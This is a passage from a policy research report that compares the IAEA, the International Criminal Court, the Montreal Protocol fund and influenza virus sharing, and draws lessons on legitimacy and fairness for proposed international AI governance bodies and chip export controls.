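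Further reform has stalled. In 1999 the General Conference approved enlarging the Board to 43 seats, but the change needs acceptance by two-thirds of the agency's members. By 2025 only 68 had accepted it, and growth in membership had raised the number required to 120. Five of the eight new seats would be designated ones, which may be one reason so few members have accepted. Twelve members still belong to no regional group, so they cannot stand for election to the Board. Kazakhstan joined a group in 2025 after trying for three decades. According to Mayhew, developing countries have usually pushed for a larger Board, while developed countries have usually resisted or delayed it.

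### Paying for inspection and for help

In June 2026 India's ambassador, speaking for the G-77 and China (2026), told the Board that the transfer of nuclear technology to developing countries was "the main statutory function of the Agency". However, the IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allots €171.4 million of the €442.1 million regular budget for 2026 to verification, far more than to any other programme. Members must pay into this budget. The technical cooperation programme, which brings developing countries equipment and training for uses such as cancer treatment and farming, expects €129.1 million from outside the regular budget, nearly all of it voluntary. The regular budget contributes another €31.1 million for managing the programme.

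In practice, members treat much of this voluntary money as an obligation. The General Conference sets a yearly target for the Technical Cooperation Fund, which was €98 million for 2025 according to the IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Fund Allocation for 2025* (2024). The G77 reported that payments reached 99.6% for that year. Members were slower to pay their compulsory dues, and the EU put the unpaid amount at €124.2 million, nearly a third of a year's total. By June 2026 the agency had enough cash to operate only until mid-August, according to the EU's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026).

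The stronger complaint is that the fund is too small. The G-77 and China (2025) pointed out that the technical cooperation programme had about €59 million of unfunded projects in 2025, equal to nearly 60% of the fund's budget. Developing countries also worry about contributions on top of the fund, which donors can give or withhold. The G-77 and China (2026) later warned that relying on this money could weaken the agency's independence. The ozone treaty avoids part of this problem because rich countries owe fixed shares to its fund.

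Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna (2026) blames the shortage on a "hyperfocus on safeguards", but that does not fully explain it, because inspection lacks money too. The 2026 plan lists about €51 million of verification work that the regular budget does not cover. Members have also frozen the regular budget without adjusting it for inflation, so a larger share for technical help would have to come from another programme.

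### Exports, exemptions and stricter inspections

Money from the agency is only a small part of what the treaty promised. A country that wants a reactor has to buy it, and the exporting countries decide among themselves what to sell and on what terms. They formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Since 1992 the group's members have agreed to refuse most nuclear sales to any country, other than the five nuclear powers, that does not accept inspection of all its nuclear facilities.

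Many developing countries regard the group as a cartel that withholds technology the treaty entitles them to. The exporters reply that the treaty also forbids them to help anyone build a bomb, and that a centrifuge can make either reactor fuel or weapons material.

In 2008 the exporters made an exception that weakened this defence. India has nuclear weapons and never joined the NPT. After reaching an understanding with the United States in July 2005, it asked for inspections of only its civilian facilities, according to the draft agreement (IAEA 2008). The Suppliers Group then exempted India from its rule on full inspection, so India could buy reactors and fuel while keeping its weapons and leaving its military sites uninspected. Brazil and South Africa had given up their weapons programmes and accepted full inspection to get the same access. Pakistan, which also has nuclear weapons and stayed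 outside the treaty, asked for similar treatment but did not get it.

Supporters of the exemption argued that India had not passed nuclear technology to others and that inspecting some of its facilities was better than inspecting none. These are serious reasons, but enforcement still looked selective because India also had a growing strategic partnership with Washington, which Pakistan lacked. The case also does not fit a simple account of North against South, since India, which gained from the exemption, had led the developing countries' campaign in 1956.

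Brazil's dispute with the agency is about how far inspections should go. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from them. The Board responded in 1997 by approving a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to places that a state has not declared. Joining is voluntary, and Brazil has declined. Brazilian governments have argued that countries without nuclear weapons should not accept new duties while the nuclear powers do so little to disarm.

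Brazil also has other reasons to refuse, since it wants to protect the design of its centrifuges and is developing a nuclear-powered submarine. Still, it accepts the ordinary IAEA inspections, and since the early 1990s it has also run a joint agency with Argentina in which each country's experts inspect the other's facilities. Its refusal is therefore better evidence that it will accept only so much under unequal terms than that it opposes inspection itself.

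### Iran since the strikes

Iran's dispute is much more serious. On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran had breached its safeguards agreement by failing for years to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities (IAEA, 2026). Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined the bombing. Israel and the United States attacked Iran again in February 2026.

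According to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026), Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since June 2025. The agency therefore cannot say what has happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. Its head, Rafael Grossi, has said this would be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran decided to make them.

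In November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran's ambassador replied that blaming his country reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV. Iran had already told the agency that it could not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities again, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). It also demanded that the agency keep information about its programme confidential. A government in Iran's position has an obvious reason not to reveal where its remaining uranium is, since the United States sits on the agency's Board. But Iran was already failing to answer the inspectors' questions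 years before the strikes.

Few other governments have backed Iran. In June 2026 the agency's board passed a resolution telling Iran to declare its uranium and let inspectors verify it. The vote was 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, according to diplomats cited in Reuters' *IAEA board passes resolution* (2026). Russia, China and Niger voted against. At least three of the 21 votes in favour came from elected members in Latin America, Africa, Asia or the Pacific, even if all seven elected European members and every designated member except Russia and China voted in favour. The abstentions suggest that many governments were unwilling either to excuse Iran or to side with the countries that had bombed it.

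Iran has not rejected inspection in principle. It told the agency that it had a "firm commitment" to resume inspections when conditions allowed. By Hurd's reasoning, offering such an excuse suggests that Iran still treats the rule as binding.

### Why most countries stayed

Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal from the NPT, and the IAEA has gained 20 members in ten years. There are three competing explanations for why countries stay in the treaty and join the agency, and each fits some countries better than others.

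In its budget document, the agency attributes its growth to the benefits of membership, namely nuclear methods for medicine, farming and water management. These can matter a great deal to a country with few radiotherapy machines. But if the G77's 134 members shared the technical cooperation money for 2026 equally, each would get less than €1 million. The money is also chronically short, and developing countries have responded by asking for more while remaining members. The benefits may explain why their diplomats are so active in the agency, but they are too small to explain on their own why a government would give up the option of nuclear weapons.

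Security explains that choice better. A country without nuclear weapons gains from knowing that its neighbours have none either, and it cannot easily check this by itself. Latin American governments agreed in 1967, before the NPT existed, to keep nuclear weapons out of their region, and chose the IAEA to verify it. Southeast Asian and African governments signed similar treaties in the 1990s. Brazil and Argentina opened their nuclear facilities to each other after years of rivalry. The strikes on Iran weaken the security argument in one respect, since they show that accepting inspections does not protect a country from attack.

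The remaining explanation is that countries accept inspection under pressure. The exporters' rules require it of any country that buys a reactor, and powerful states can threaten sanctions or worse. This helps explain the behaviour of countries that want a large nuclear industry, especially those that want to enrich uranium. It explains less about the many countries with no reactor and no plans for one, although a government that depends on American aid may have had other reasons to sign. Inspection places almost no burden on these countries because they have very little to inspect.

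On this evidence, security probably mattered most in decisions to renounce weapons, and pressure was decisive in a few hard cases. Many governments have kept accepting the agency's inspections despite disliking the terms. That comes close to passing Scholte's test for legitimacy, though none of this evidence proves that governments consider the agency legitimate.

### Seats without expertise

A former IAEA specialist in using nuclear methods against ocean plastic doubts that more seats would have given poor countries much more influence. In Envoy's *The Illusion of Inclusion*, the specialist describes arriving at the agency and finding directors and senior officials from developing countries in decision-making roles. But many of their home countries had too few trained graduates and specialists to make use of the fields these officials oversaw. The most talented people had studied in Europe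 or North America, and poor research funding at home gave them little reason to return. The specialist sees the same pattern in the UN's new scientific panel on AI.

This is one person's account, without names or figures, and it concerns the agency's staff. The statute bars staff from taking instructions from any government, so a director from Ghana does not represent Ghana in the way its Board member does. But the Board has a similar problem, because a delegate who has to vote on a technical report needs people at home who can read it critically. India's record supports this. It had a serious nuclear programme of its own by 1956, and its delegates came to Washington with a plan for the whole Board.

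Expertise makes a seat on the Board more useful, but training alone would not have secured one, and countries with expertise have been kept out. Morocco stood for election to the Board in 1957 and did not get enough votes. Kazakhstan, a large uranium producer, waited three decades for a regional group to admit it.

### What the proposals for an AI agency copy

Under most proposals for an "IAEA for AI", inspectors would track advanced chips instead of uranium, since chips can also be counted. Developers need very large numbers of these chips to train the most capable AI systems, so registering chips and inspecting data centres could reveal who is training what.

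*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets out one of the most detailed plans. An International AI Agency would grow out of the network of government testing institutes and the AI summits. It would begin by evaluating models, then monitor whether countries met common safeguards, and later try out audits of data centres. It would also promote research, access to AI and benefit-sharing. A "Secure Chips Agreement" would support the agency by barring imports of the most advanced chips into any country whose regulation it had not certified.

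Belfield's plan thus copies inspection, the offer of technology in return, and the exporters' power to refuse to supply it. It has no counterpart to the nuclear powers' promise to disarm. Instead, the United States and its allies would pool the largest training runs in a joint project, and other countries would receive a share of the benefits. He argues that this would be more legitimate than a project run by a technology company or a single state. Governments in Washington and London may see it that way, but one in Nairobi or Brasília could reasonably see a permanent class of AI powers, since the plan doesn't promise that the arrangement is temporary.

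*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a full draft treaty and presents its numerical limits as guesses. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs and verify the caps by tracking chips. Both countries would accept the limits themselves, so the treaty would lack the NPT's most resented feature, which is that the strongest states follow different rules from everyone else. In exchange, other countries would mainly get protection from a catastrophe. This is a good exchange for a government that believes superintelligence could be catastrophic, but it offers little to one that mostly wants computing power for its hospitals and farms.

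A third proposal, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), describes the NPT and the IAEA as a system in which governments agree on rules, verify compliance and enforce it. The enforcement is doubtful. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that it depends on the Security Council, where a permanent member can veto action against an ally. An AI agency that referred violations to the Council would have the same weakness, and the countries with vetoes include the United States and China, which have the leading AI companies.

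The comparison with nuclear weapons is also weak because AI does not inspire the same shared fear. Governments accepted nuclear inspection largely because they feared a neighbour's bomb, and the world had seen what a bomb did to Hiroshima. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of proposals that make this comparison, observes that there is no similar agreement about the dangers of AI. Few African or Latin American governments worry about a neighbour's AI model. An AI agency would therefore have to rely more on benefits and pressure, which explain less of the IAEA's success.

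### Limits on chip exports

Export limits on chips invite the same accusation as limits on nuclear equipment, and in some ways a stronger one. Countries that refuse to sell centrifuges can cite a treaty that most of their customers have signed, but no such treaty covers chips. In January 2025 the American government published a rule that gave 18 allies almost unrestricted access to advanced AI chips and capped sales to most other countries, including India, Brazil and Kenya. A new administration withdrew the rule four months later, but it showed that a single exporter could rank other countries without consulting those it ranked lower.

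Importers of AI chips also have fewer alternative suppliers than importers of nuclear equipment. Belfield notes that each type of equipment on the nuclear suppliers' dual-use list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. He sees this as an advantage because it makes controls easier to enforce, but it also means that a country refused by one supplier may have nowhere else to buy. Chips have far more everyday uses than centrifuges, so a refusal could hold back a country's banks and universities as well as its military.

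His chip agreement would be fairer than a list of favoured countries if the agency certified every government by the same published test. Most developing countries would have little to fear from inspection, since only five to ten companies train systems large enough to need it. But they could lose access to chips for failing a test they had no part in writing. The exemption for India suggests that exporters may waive the test when a strategically important country fails it.

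### Whether a small group would be faster

Belfield proposes to deal with slow negotiations by starting with allies and expanding, which is the small-club approach that Adan weighed. The nuclear record gives this approach some support. Eight governments wrote the first draft of the IAEA statute, and twelve revised it in a few months before 86 states met to approve it. The process would probably have taken much longer if all 86 had written the first draft together.

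A small group can still be slow. The UN Atomic Energy Commission, which tried to control nuclear technology from 1946, was about as small as the twelve-nation group and achieved almost nothing in six years because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree. An AI group that included China could stall in the same way, while one without China would move faster but could not inspect one of the two leading AI powers.

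Expanding later is also hard. The twelve-nation group brought in India and Brazil before the statute was final, and India used that chance to redesign the Board. Countries that wanted changes after 1957 had to persuade members who already held seats, and the 1999 enlargement is still not in force. A small group that intends to admit others would do better to write the terms of entry and the division of seats into its founding agreement, while it still needs their cooperation.

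Such a group could do useful technical work in the meantime. Current proposals depend on tools that are not yet ready, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof that a training run complied with the rules, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The leading AI countries could develop these tools by inspecting one another first. The nuclear powers never accepted that burden, since the NPT lets them choose which of their civilian sites, if any, to open to inspectors.

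## The International Criminal Court and African governments

The IAEA's Board has always reserved seats for the most technically advanced countries, but the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague gives each of its 125 member states one vote. The members elect the judges and the prosecutor and set the budget. Equal votes were not enough to secure lasting support from African governments, which were at first among the court's firmest supporters. Of the first 60 states to ratify its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, 27 were African, according to Dancy, Dutton and colleagues (2019), in *What Determines Perceptions of Bias toward the International Criminal Court?* But in 2009, seven years after the court opened, the African Union told its members not to help the court arrest a president. A decade later, only 31% of the South Africans in the elite survey had confidence in the court.

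### How a case begins

The court tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and other atrocities when their own country's courts cannot or will not. A member state can ask the prosecutor to investigate, or the prosecutor can start an investigation with the judges' permission. The UN Security Council can also refer a situation to the court, even in a country that never joined, and can suspend a case for a year at a time.

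This makes the court an imperfect test of whether equal votes confer legitimacy. Members have an equal say in choosing the prosecutor, but only those on the Security Council have a say in what it refers to the court or suspends. Three of the five countries with a veto on the Council (the United States, Russia and China) do not belong to the court.

### From support to dispute

By early 2005, the governments of Uganda, the Democratic Republic of Congo and the Central African Republic had requested the court's first investigations. The first suspects were mostly rebels and militia leaders, and the African Union did not object.

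In March 2005 the Security Council referred the conflict in Darfur to the International Criminal Court, although Sudan was not a member of the court. Four years later the judges issued a warrant for Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, their first for a serving head of state. The African Union asked the Council to suspend the case, arguing that it endangered peace talks. The Council did not answer, and in July 2009 the Union decided that its members "shall not cooperate" in arresting him, though Chad entered a reservation to the decision (African Union, *Decision on the meeting of African States Parties to the Rome Statute*, 2009).

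The Kenyan cases widened the dispute. Violence after the December 2007 election killed about 1,100 people and drove more than 600,000 from their homes. A Kenyan commission recommended a special tribunal, but the government never created one. The prosecutor therefore opened an investigation on his own initiative for the first time. In December 2010 he named six suspects, including Uhuru Kenyatta and William Ruto, who had been on opposite sides of the violence. The two then ran for office together, campaigned against the court, and won the 2013 election.

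In October 2013 the African Union declared that no serving African leader should face charges before an international court. Its *Decisions and Declarations* (2013) also stated that Kenyatta would not appear in The Hague until the UN Security Council and the court had dealt with the African Union's concerns. Kenya and some others wanted a general refusal to cooperate with the court or even a mass withdrawal, but the summit did not go that far, according to *African Union* (2013), a statement by NPWJ, a group that campaigns for international justice. In November seven of the Security Council's fifteen members voted to suspend the Kenyan cases, two short of the number required.

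Kenyatta appeared in The Hague in 2014, but the case against him collapsed that December, and the case against Ruto collapsed in April 2016. Dancy and colleagues report that critics blamed mistakes by the prosecutor, while the prosecutor's office accused the Kenyan government of bribing, intimidating and killing witnesses.

Seven African governments have since given formal notice that they are leaving.

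| Country | Notice | Circumstances | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burundi | October 2016 | The prosecutor had begun examining political killings there | Left in October 2017 |
| South Africa | October 2016 | It had let Bashir leave the country in 2015 instead of arresting him | Revoked the notice in March 2017, after a South African court ruled that parliament had to approve it |
| The Gambia | November 2016 | Its authoritarian president lost an election weeks later | His successor revoked the notice in February 2017 |
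| Niger | June 2026 | Military government whose forces face accusations of atrocities | Due to leave in June 2027 |
| Burkina Faso | June 2026 | As in Niger | Due to leave in June 2027 |
| Mali | June 2026 | As in Niger, and the court has investigated there since 2013 | Due to leave in June 2027 |
| Chad | July 2026 | The United States had urged it to reconsider its membership | Due to leave in July 2027 |

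Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger announced an "immediate" withdrawal in September 2025, calling the court "a global symbol of selective justice", according to Xinhua's *Mali, Burkina Faso, Niger withdraw from ICC's Rome Statute* (2025). But the one-year notice period begins only when a government notifies the UN, and the three governments did that nine months after their announcement. Human Rights Watch's *Sahel Countries’ Withdrawal From ICC Betrays Victims* (2026) points out that they can still change their minds and that they remain answerable for crimes committed while they were members.

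### The charge of selective enforcement

African critics accuse the court of enforcing a common rule mainly against Africans. The court's record over its first two decades gave them good grounds. As late as 2019, all its prosecutions concerned African conflicts (Rukooko and Silverman, 2019, *The International Criminal Court and Africa*). The court held nobody from outside Africa until March 2025, when the Philippines handed over its former president, Rodrigo Duterte.

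The Security Council's role strengthens the charge. The Council referred Darfur to the court in 2005 and Libya in 2011, but Russia and China vetoed a referral of Syria in 2014 that most of the Council supported. The Darfur resolution also exempted personnel from non-member states other than Sudan who served in UN or African Union missions there. The United States, which had not joined the court, had demanded this clause. Sudan had not joined either, but its president still faced arrest under the court's treaty.

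African governments tried to end the UN Security Council's sole power to suspend the court's cases. In 2009 South Africa proposed that the UN General Assembly, where every country has one vote, should be able to suspend a case if the Council failed to decide. The court's members never adopted the proposal.

The court's defenders reply that African governments requested many of these investigations themselves. Dancy and colleagues count five such requests. This is a good answer to the claim that prosecutors in The Hague went looking for African suspects, but a weaker one to the complaint that they did too little elsewhere. Nor does it show that the governments trusted the court, since a government can welcome the prosecution of its enemies without accepting that the court may prosecute its own ministers. Uganda's government asked for an investigation of a war it was fighting against rebels,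 and the court charged only rebels.

The African Union protested when the International Criminal Court charged leaders in power, as in Sudan, Libya and Kenya, but stayed silent when the suspects were rebels or opposition politicians. Leaders facing charges had an obvious motive to allege bias, which is a reason to doubt their sincerity but does not make the allegation false.

The court was also responsible for some of the selectivity. In 2021 its prosecutor, Karim Khan, announced that the investigation in Afghanistan would focus on the Taliban and Islamic State and give lower priority to American forces. He cited limited resources, and the Taliban had probably committed far more crimes. But the United States had sanctioned his predecessor over this investigation, so the decision looked like a reward for threatening the court.

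Fatou Bensouda, a Gambian, was the court's prosecutor from 2012 to 2021 and had the African Union's backing when she was elected. The Gambia gave notice of withdrawal from the court while she was in office. Giving member states equal votes and electing an African prosecutor did not settle the dispute over which leaders the court pursued.

### What withdrawals show

A withdrawal from the ICC can easily mislead observers about the court's legitimacy. Most governments that gave notice had something to fear from the court or a quarrel with it. The Gambia then stayed because of an election, and South Africa because of a domestic court ruling, although the ICC had changed very little in the few months since they gave notice.

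Mali and Burkina Faso were among 13 African states that had publicly reaffirmed their commitment to the court when the African Union adopted a "withdrawal strategy" in January 2017. The strategy only recommended further research on leaving collectively, according to Human Rights Watch's *AU's 'ICC Withdrawal Strategy' Less than Meets the Eye* (2017), although headlines presented it as a call for a mass exit. The African Union's *Decisions, Declarations, Resolution and Motion* (2017) shows that Burkina Faso was also one of 16 states that entered reservations to the strategy. Since then, the court has taken on more cases outside Africa, which should have weakened the complaint that it is biased against Africa. But soldiers have also seized power in both countries, and Human Rights Watch accuses the two countries' forces of mass killings of civilians.

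Predictions of a general exodus have so far been wrong. When South Africa gave notice of withdrawal, *The African Union and the International Criminal Court* (Jeangène Vilmer, 2016) predicted that Kenya and probably Uganda would follow, but neither has left. At the end of August 2026, 29 of the court's 33 African members had given no notice of withdrawal. Staying doesn't prove that they consider the court legitimate, since a government with nothing to fear from it loses little by remaining a member. But it does show that Africa as a whole has not rejected the court, even though the African Union has criticized it for years.

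### Did African publics agree?

The best survey evidence comes from Kenya, where people had strong reasons to follow the cases. In October and November 2015, Dancy and colleagues interviewed 507 people in areas where violence followed the 2007 election. About 34% agreed that the court was biased against Africa, 46% disagreed, and the rest were neutral or did not know.

Opinion divided along ethnic lines. Among Kikuyu and Kalenjin, the communities of Kenyatta and Ruto, 53% called the court biased, compared with 24% of other Kenyans. But 55% of Kikuyu and Kalenjin disagreed that the court had no right to charge Kenyans. Many of them evidently thought the court had a right to act but was using it unfairly. By Scholte's test, they came close to regarding the court as legitimate.

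People who had suffered or witnessed the violence had nearly three times lower odds of calling the court biased than other people, according to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Allegations of bias of the International Criminal Court against Africa*. Half of the sample had witnessed violence, so the survey probably overstates support for the court in Kenya as a whole. But a national poll had similar results. Lekalake and Buchanan-Clarke (2015) report in *Support for the International Criminal Court in Africa* that 55% of Kenyans considered the court impartial and the same share opposed withdrawal.

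The leaders' campaign may still have changed minds. In mid-2010 nearly 70% of Kenyans wanted the six suspects tried in The Hague, and by mid-2013 only 39% said they supported the court. The two polls asked different questions, so the real fall in support could be smaller. In a 2013 exit poll of about 6,000 people, only 3% named the court as the most important issue, so the campaign apparently did not make it decisive for voters.

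The Kenyan public was less hostile to the court than Kenya's leaders were. The gap could be different elsewhere, especially in countries where people knew of the court only through news from abroad. The Kenyan results also show why a single national average would be a poor guide for a new institution, since the people it charges and the people it is meant to protect may judge it very differently.

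### Warrants outside Africa, and American sanctions

The court issued arrest warrants for Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, in March 2023 and for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, in November 2024. The surveys of Kenyans and of elites predate both warrants, so they can't show whether the warrants improved the court's standing in the Global South. Governments' behaviour since then provides evidence both for and against an improvement.

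South Africa tried to leave the court in 2016. In November 2023, it joined Bangladesh, Bolivia, Comoros and Djibouti in asking the court to investigate crimes in the Palestinian territories. The request suggests that South African officials thought the court could act against an ally of the United States. It may also repeat the earlier pattern of governments liking the court best when it pursues people they oppose. President Joe Biden was also inconsistent, calling the warrant for Putin justified and the one for Netanyahu "outrageous".

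The new cases did not satisfy the governments leaving the court. Chad complained in July 2026 that nine of the court's 13 investigations and six of its seven detainees were African, according to Xinhua's *Chad announces withdrawal from International Criminal Court* (2026). That leaves four investigations elsewhere, which looks too low, since the Coalition for the International Criminal Court's *Wave of Withdrawals and New US Campaign Threaten Victims’ Access to Justice* (2026) lists six, including Ukraine and Venezuela. But although the court has issued warrants for Putin and Netanyahu, neither has stood trial, and Chad could reasonably say that most of the court's detainees were still African.

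The United States has tried to stop the court from investigating Americans and their allies. By November 2026 it had sanctioned nine of the 18 judges and the court itself, the court's president told the UN (Akane (2026), in *Presentation of the Court’s Annual Report to the United Nations*). In July the US launched a campaign to dismantle the court "brick by brick". The Coalition reports that American officials urged countries to leave the court and threatened to cut aid to those that kept supporting it.

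These sanctions make it harder to call the court a Western tool, but they also make the motives for the latest withdrawals less clear. Chad disclosed that American officials had raised its membership in a telephone call the week before it announced its withdrawal. According to *Chad to withdraw from ICC over alleged bias against Africa* (Boechat, 2026), Chad's foreign minister denied acting at Washington's request. Chad's complaint about bias may be sincere, but a wish to please Washington would have led to the same decision.

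Member governments have also defended the court under this pressure. The Hague Insider's *After the ICC Assembly* (2026) reports that in December 2026 the court's 125 members, including those due to leave, agreed unanimously on a joint diplomatic response to the sanctions. But each government risks little by joining a unanimous decision. Governments will find it harder to defend the court if Washington carries out its threats against poor countries that stay.

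### An AI body that can open inquiries

Suppose 100 governments create a body to investigate serious AI accidents and give each member one vote. The United States and China stay out, as they did with the court. The body's first inquiries concern a hospital in Lagos that used a diagnostic model carelessly and a small lender in São Paulo whose software defrauded its customers. Each inquiry might be justified, but together they would look much like the court's early caseload.

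The body could avoid this by investigating harm in any member country, wherever the developer was based. The court can similarly prosecute crimes committed on its members' territory, which is how it could charge Israel's prime minister although Israel is not a member. Investigators could then examine how an American model caused damage in Kenya, but they would need American permission to enter the company's offices in California. Without it, they might have to rely on records and victims in Kenya.

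The body would also need firm rules for choosing cases. If the founding agreement required an inquiry whenever an accident passed a published threshold of harm, officials would find it harder to spare a powerful country. They could also publish their reasons whenever they closed a case or gave it low priority. No outside council of powerful states should be able to start or suspend inquiries, because that would make equal votes inside the body matter much less.

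Leaders might resist an AI inspectorate less fiercely than they resisted the court, since its inquiries would rarely threaten to put a president in prison. But a government could defend a national AI company as a strategic asset, and applying rules evenly would bring the inspectorate into conflict with the strongest states sooner. The United States showed little hostility to the court over its early African cases but imposed severe sanctions once the court pursued Israeli leaders. In 2026 the court's members had to move their annual meeting from New York to The Hague, partly because of sanctions and visa restrictions, according to the Assembly of States Parties (2026). An AI inspectorate that rented American computing power to run its tests would be even more exposed to such pressure, so it would need suppliers in several countries before it opened its first difficult case.

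## The ozone fund and influenza virus sharing

African governments could threaten to leave the criminal court, but that gave them little leverage over the Security Council, whose decisions they resented most. In two other disputes, developing countries had something that richer countries needed. India and China stayed out of the treaty that protects the ozone layer until its members agreed to pay for the switch to safer chemicals. Indonesia stopped sending bird flu viruses to the World Health Organization (WHO) and demanded a share of the vaccines that companies made from them. Both disputes ended in written promises of benefits, but the ozone promise was much firmer.

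### Why India and China held back

The 1987 Montreal Protocol limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foams. Rich countries had used most of them. The protocol gave developing countries with low consumption ten extra years to comply but set aside no money for substitutes, which a few Western companies were developing.

India and China used few CFCs at the time, but they had more than a third of the world's people, most of whom did not yet own a refrigerator. Their bargaining power came from the CFCs they might use later. If both countries had stayed outside the treaty and made refrigerators with CFCs, they could have cancelled out much of the members' cuts.

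UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* records both among the 42 non-member states that attended the members' London meeting in June 1990. The United States had opposed a new fund until shortly before the meeting because it feared setting a precedent for climate change. The members added a clause stating that the arrangement did not prejudge how they would handle other environmental problems.

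UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)* sets out the resulting bargain, in which rich members must pay the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance, meaning the extra cost of doing without the banned chemicals. If a refrigerator factory in Pune needs $1.4 million of new equipment to comply, and would otherwise have spent $1 million on ordinary equipment, it can claim the $400,000 difference.

The amendment also states that developing countries' capacity to comply will depend on this money and on the transfer of technology. A developing country that cannot meet its obligations because the help has not arrived may notify the treaty's secretariat. The members must then consider what to do, and in the meantime they may not start proceedings against it for breaking the rules. India and China therefore kept some of their bargaining power after they joined.

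At a meeting in June 1991, China announced that it would join and the members raised the fund's initial budget to $200 million, according to Hansard (1991), the record of Britain's parliament. India joined a year later.

Besides offering money, the protocol encouraged countries to join by barring members from trading CFCs, and later some products containing them, with non-members. Indian or Chinese manufacturers that hoped to export refrigerators therefore had a reason to want their governments to join. In *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, Pfluger (2010) credits the treaty's success to the negotiations that produced the fund and the rules on technology transfer, but warns against copying the treaty elsewhere.

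### A committee that neither side controls

Donors wanted to put the money under the World Bank, where countries' votes are weighted by economic size. Developing countries wanted a separate fund. They compromised on a Multilateral Fund with its own Executive Committee, which hires the World Bank and UN agencies to carry out projects.

Seven developed and seven developing countries sit on the committee, according to UNEP's *Terms of reference for the Executive Committee*. Each group chooses its own members, and the chair alternates between the groups every year. The fund pays the travel costs of delegates from developing countries, so a poor government can afford to use its seat.

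The committee first tries to reach consensus. If that fails, a proposal needs two-thirds of the members voting and also a majority within each group. When all fourteen members vote, two-thirds means at least ten votes. If all seven developed countries and three developing ones supported a plan to pay less for converting factories, it would have ten votes but still fail, because three is not a majority of the seven developing countries. Six developed and four developing countries could pass it. The rule also protects donors, since seven developing countries and three donors cannot vote through an increase in spending.

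With full attendance, requiring a majority in each group changes the result only when a proposal gets exactly ten votes, split seven to three between the groups. Any eleven votes must include at least four from each group. The equal division of seats therefore gives each group most of its protection against being outvoted by the other. The extra requirement matters more when delegates are absent. If three developing countries are absent, eleven members vote and a two-thirds majority takes eight votes. The seven developed countries could reach eight with the support of one developing country, but they would still need three of the four developing countries present.

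UNEP's *Executive Committee* gives the purpose of the rule as "ensuring that neither donors nor recipients dominate" the fund. This balance matters because the committee decides which kinds of project qualify for money and approves every project with agreed costs above $500,000. A developing country that disagrees with a decision on a smaller project can ask the committee to review it.

### Money spent and chemicals eliminated

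The ozone fund had approved more than $3.0 billion of activities by its executive committee's 75th meeting in 2015, according to the Climate and Clean Air Coalition's *75th Meeting of The Executive Committee of The Multilateral Fund*. That is roughly $125 million a year, close to what the IAEA expects for its technical help in 2026. The ozone fund was not unusually generous, but a government could check whether it kept its promise by comparing the money it received with the cost of converting its factories. The promise of nuclear technology is too open-ended for such a comparison.

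The Multilateral Fund, which members refill every three years, pays to close chemical plants, convert factories, and train technicians and customs officers. It also pays for national ozone offices, so each government has a few officials who know the treaty and whose work depends on it.

Every UN member state has joined the protocol. Developing countries had to give up CFCs by 2010, apart from a few exempt uses such as asthma inhalers, and almost all did. Members have together phased out nearly 99% of their use of the ozone-depleting chemicals the protocol controls.

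The one serious breach involved CFC-11, a banned chemical used in foam. In 2018, scientists reported that CFC-11 emissions had been rising since about 2012, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The fund had already paid China to close its CFC plants. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities cracked down. Payment had brought China into the treaty and shut most of its production, but detecting the breach required independent measurements of the air.

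The fund also deserves only part of the credit, because the trade restrictions helped and the chemical industry found substitutes at a tolerable price. The case is also limited as evidence about legitimacy. Developing countries gained money and half the seats in the same agreement, so we cannot tell from their later cooperation which mattered more.

### Indonesia's refusal

For about fifty years, countries had sent influenza viruses to a WHO network. National laboratories passed samples to four centres, in Tokyo, Melbourne, London and Atlanta, which tracked how the virus was changing and supplied strains for vaccines. CIDRAP News' *System for global pandemic vaccine development challenged* (2007) describes the system as relying on goodwill and offering contributing countries no compensation.

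Indonesia found its first human cases of H5N1, a deadly bird flu, in July 2005, and soon had more deaths from it than any other country. Its officials, including the health minister, later gave their version of events in Sedyaningsih, Isfandari, Soendoro and colleagues (2008), *Towards mutual trust, transparency and equity in virus sharing mechanism*. From April 2006, foreign scientists presented analyses of Indonesian viruses at meetings without asking or telling Indonesia. Others invited Indonesian experts to be co-authors only when a paper was almost finished. In late 2006, a journalist confirmed to officials that an Australian company planned to make a vaccine from a virus Indonesia had sent to the WHO.

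Indonesia expected that its people would be unable to afford such a vaccine. It also objected to how the laboratories had handled its viruses, as CIDRAP News' *Indonesia details reasons for withholding H5N1 viruses* (2008) explains. Under WHO guidance from March 2005, the network's laboratories were not to pass viruses to outsiders without the supplying country's permission. The officials believed the laboratories had broken this rule, a complaint that a cheaper vaccine would not have resolved.

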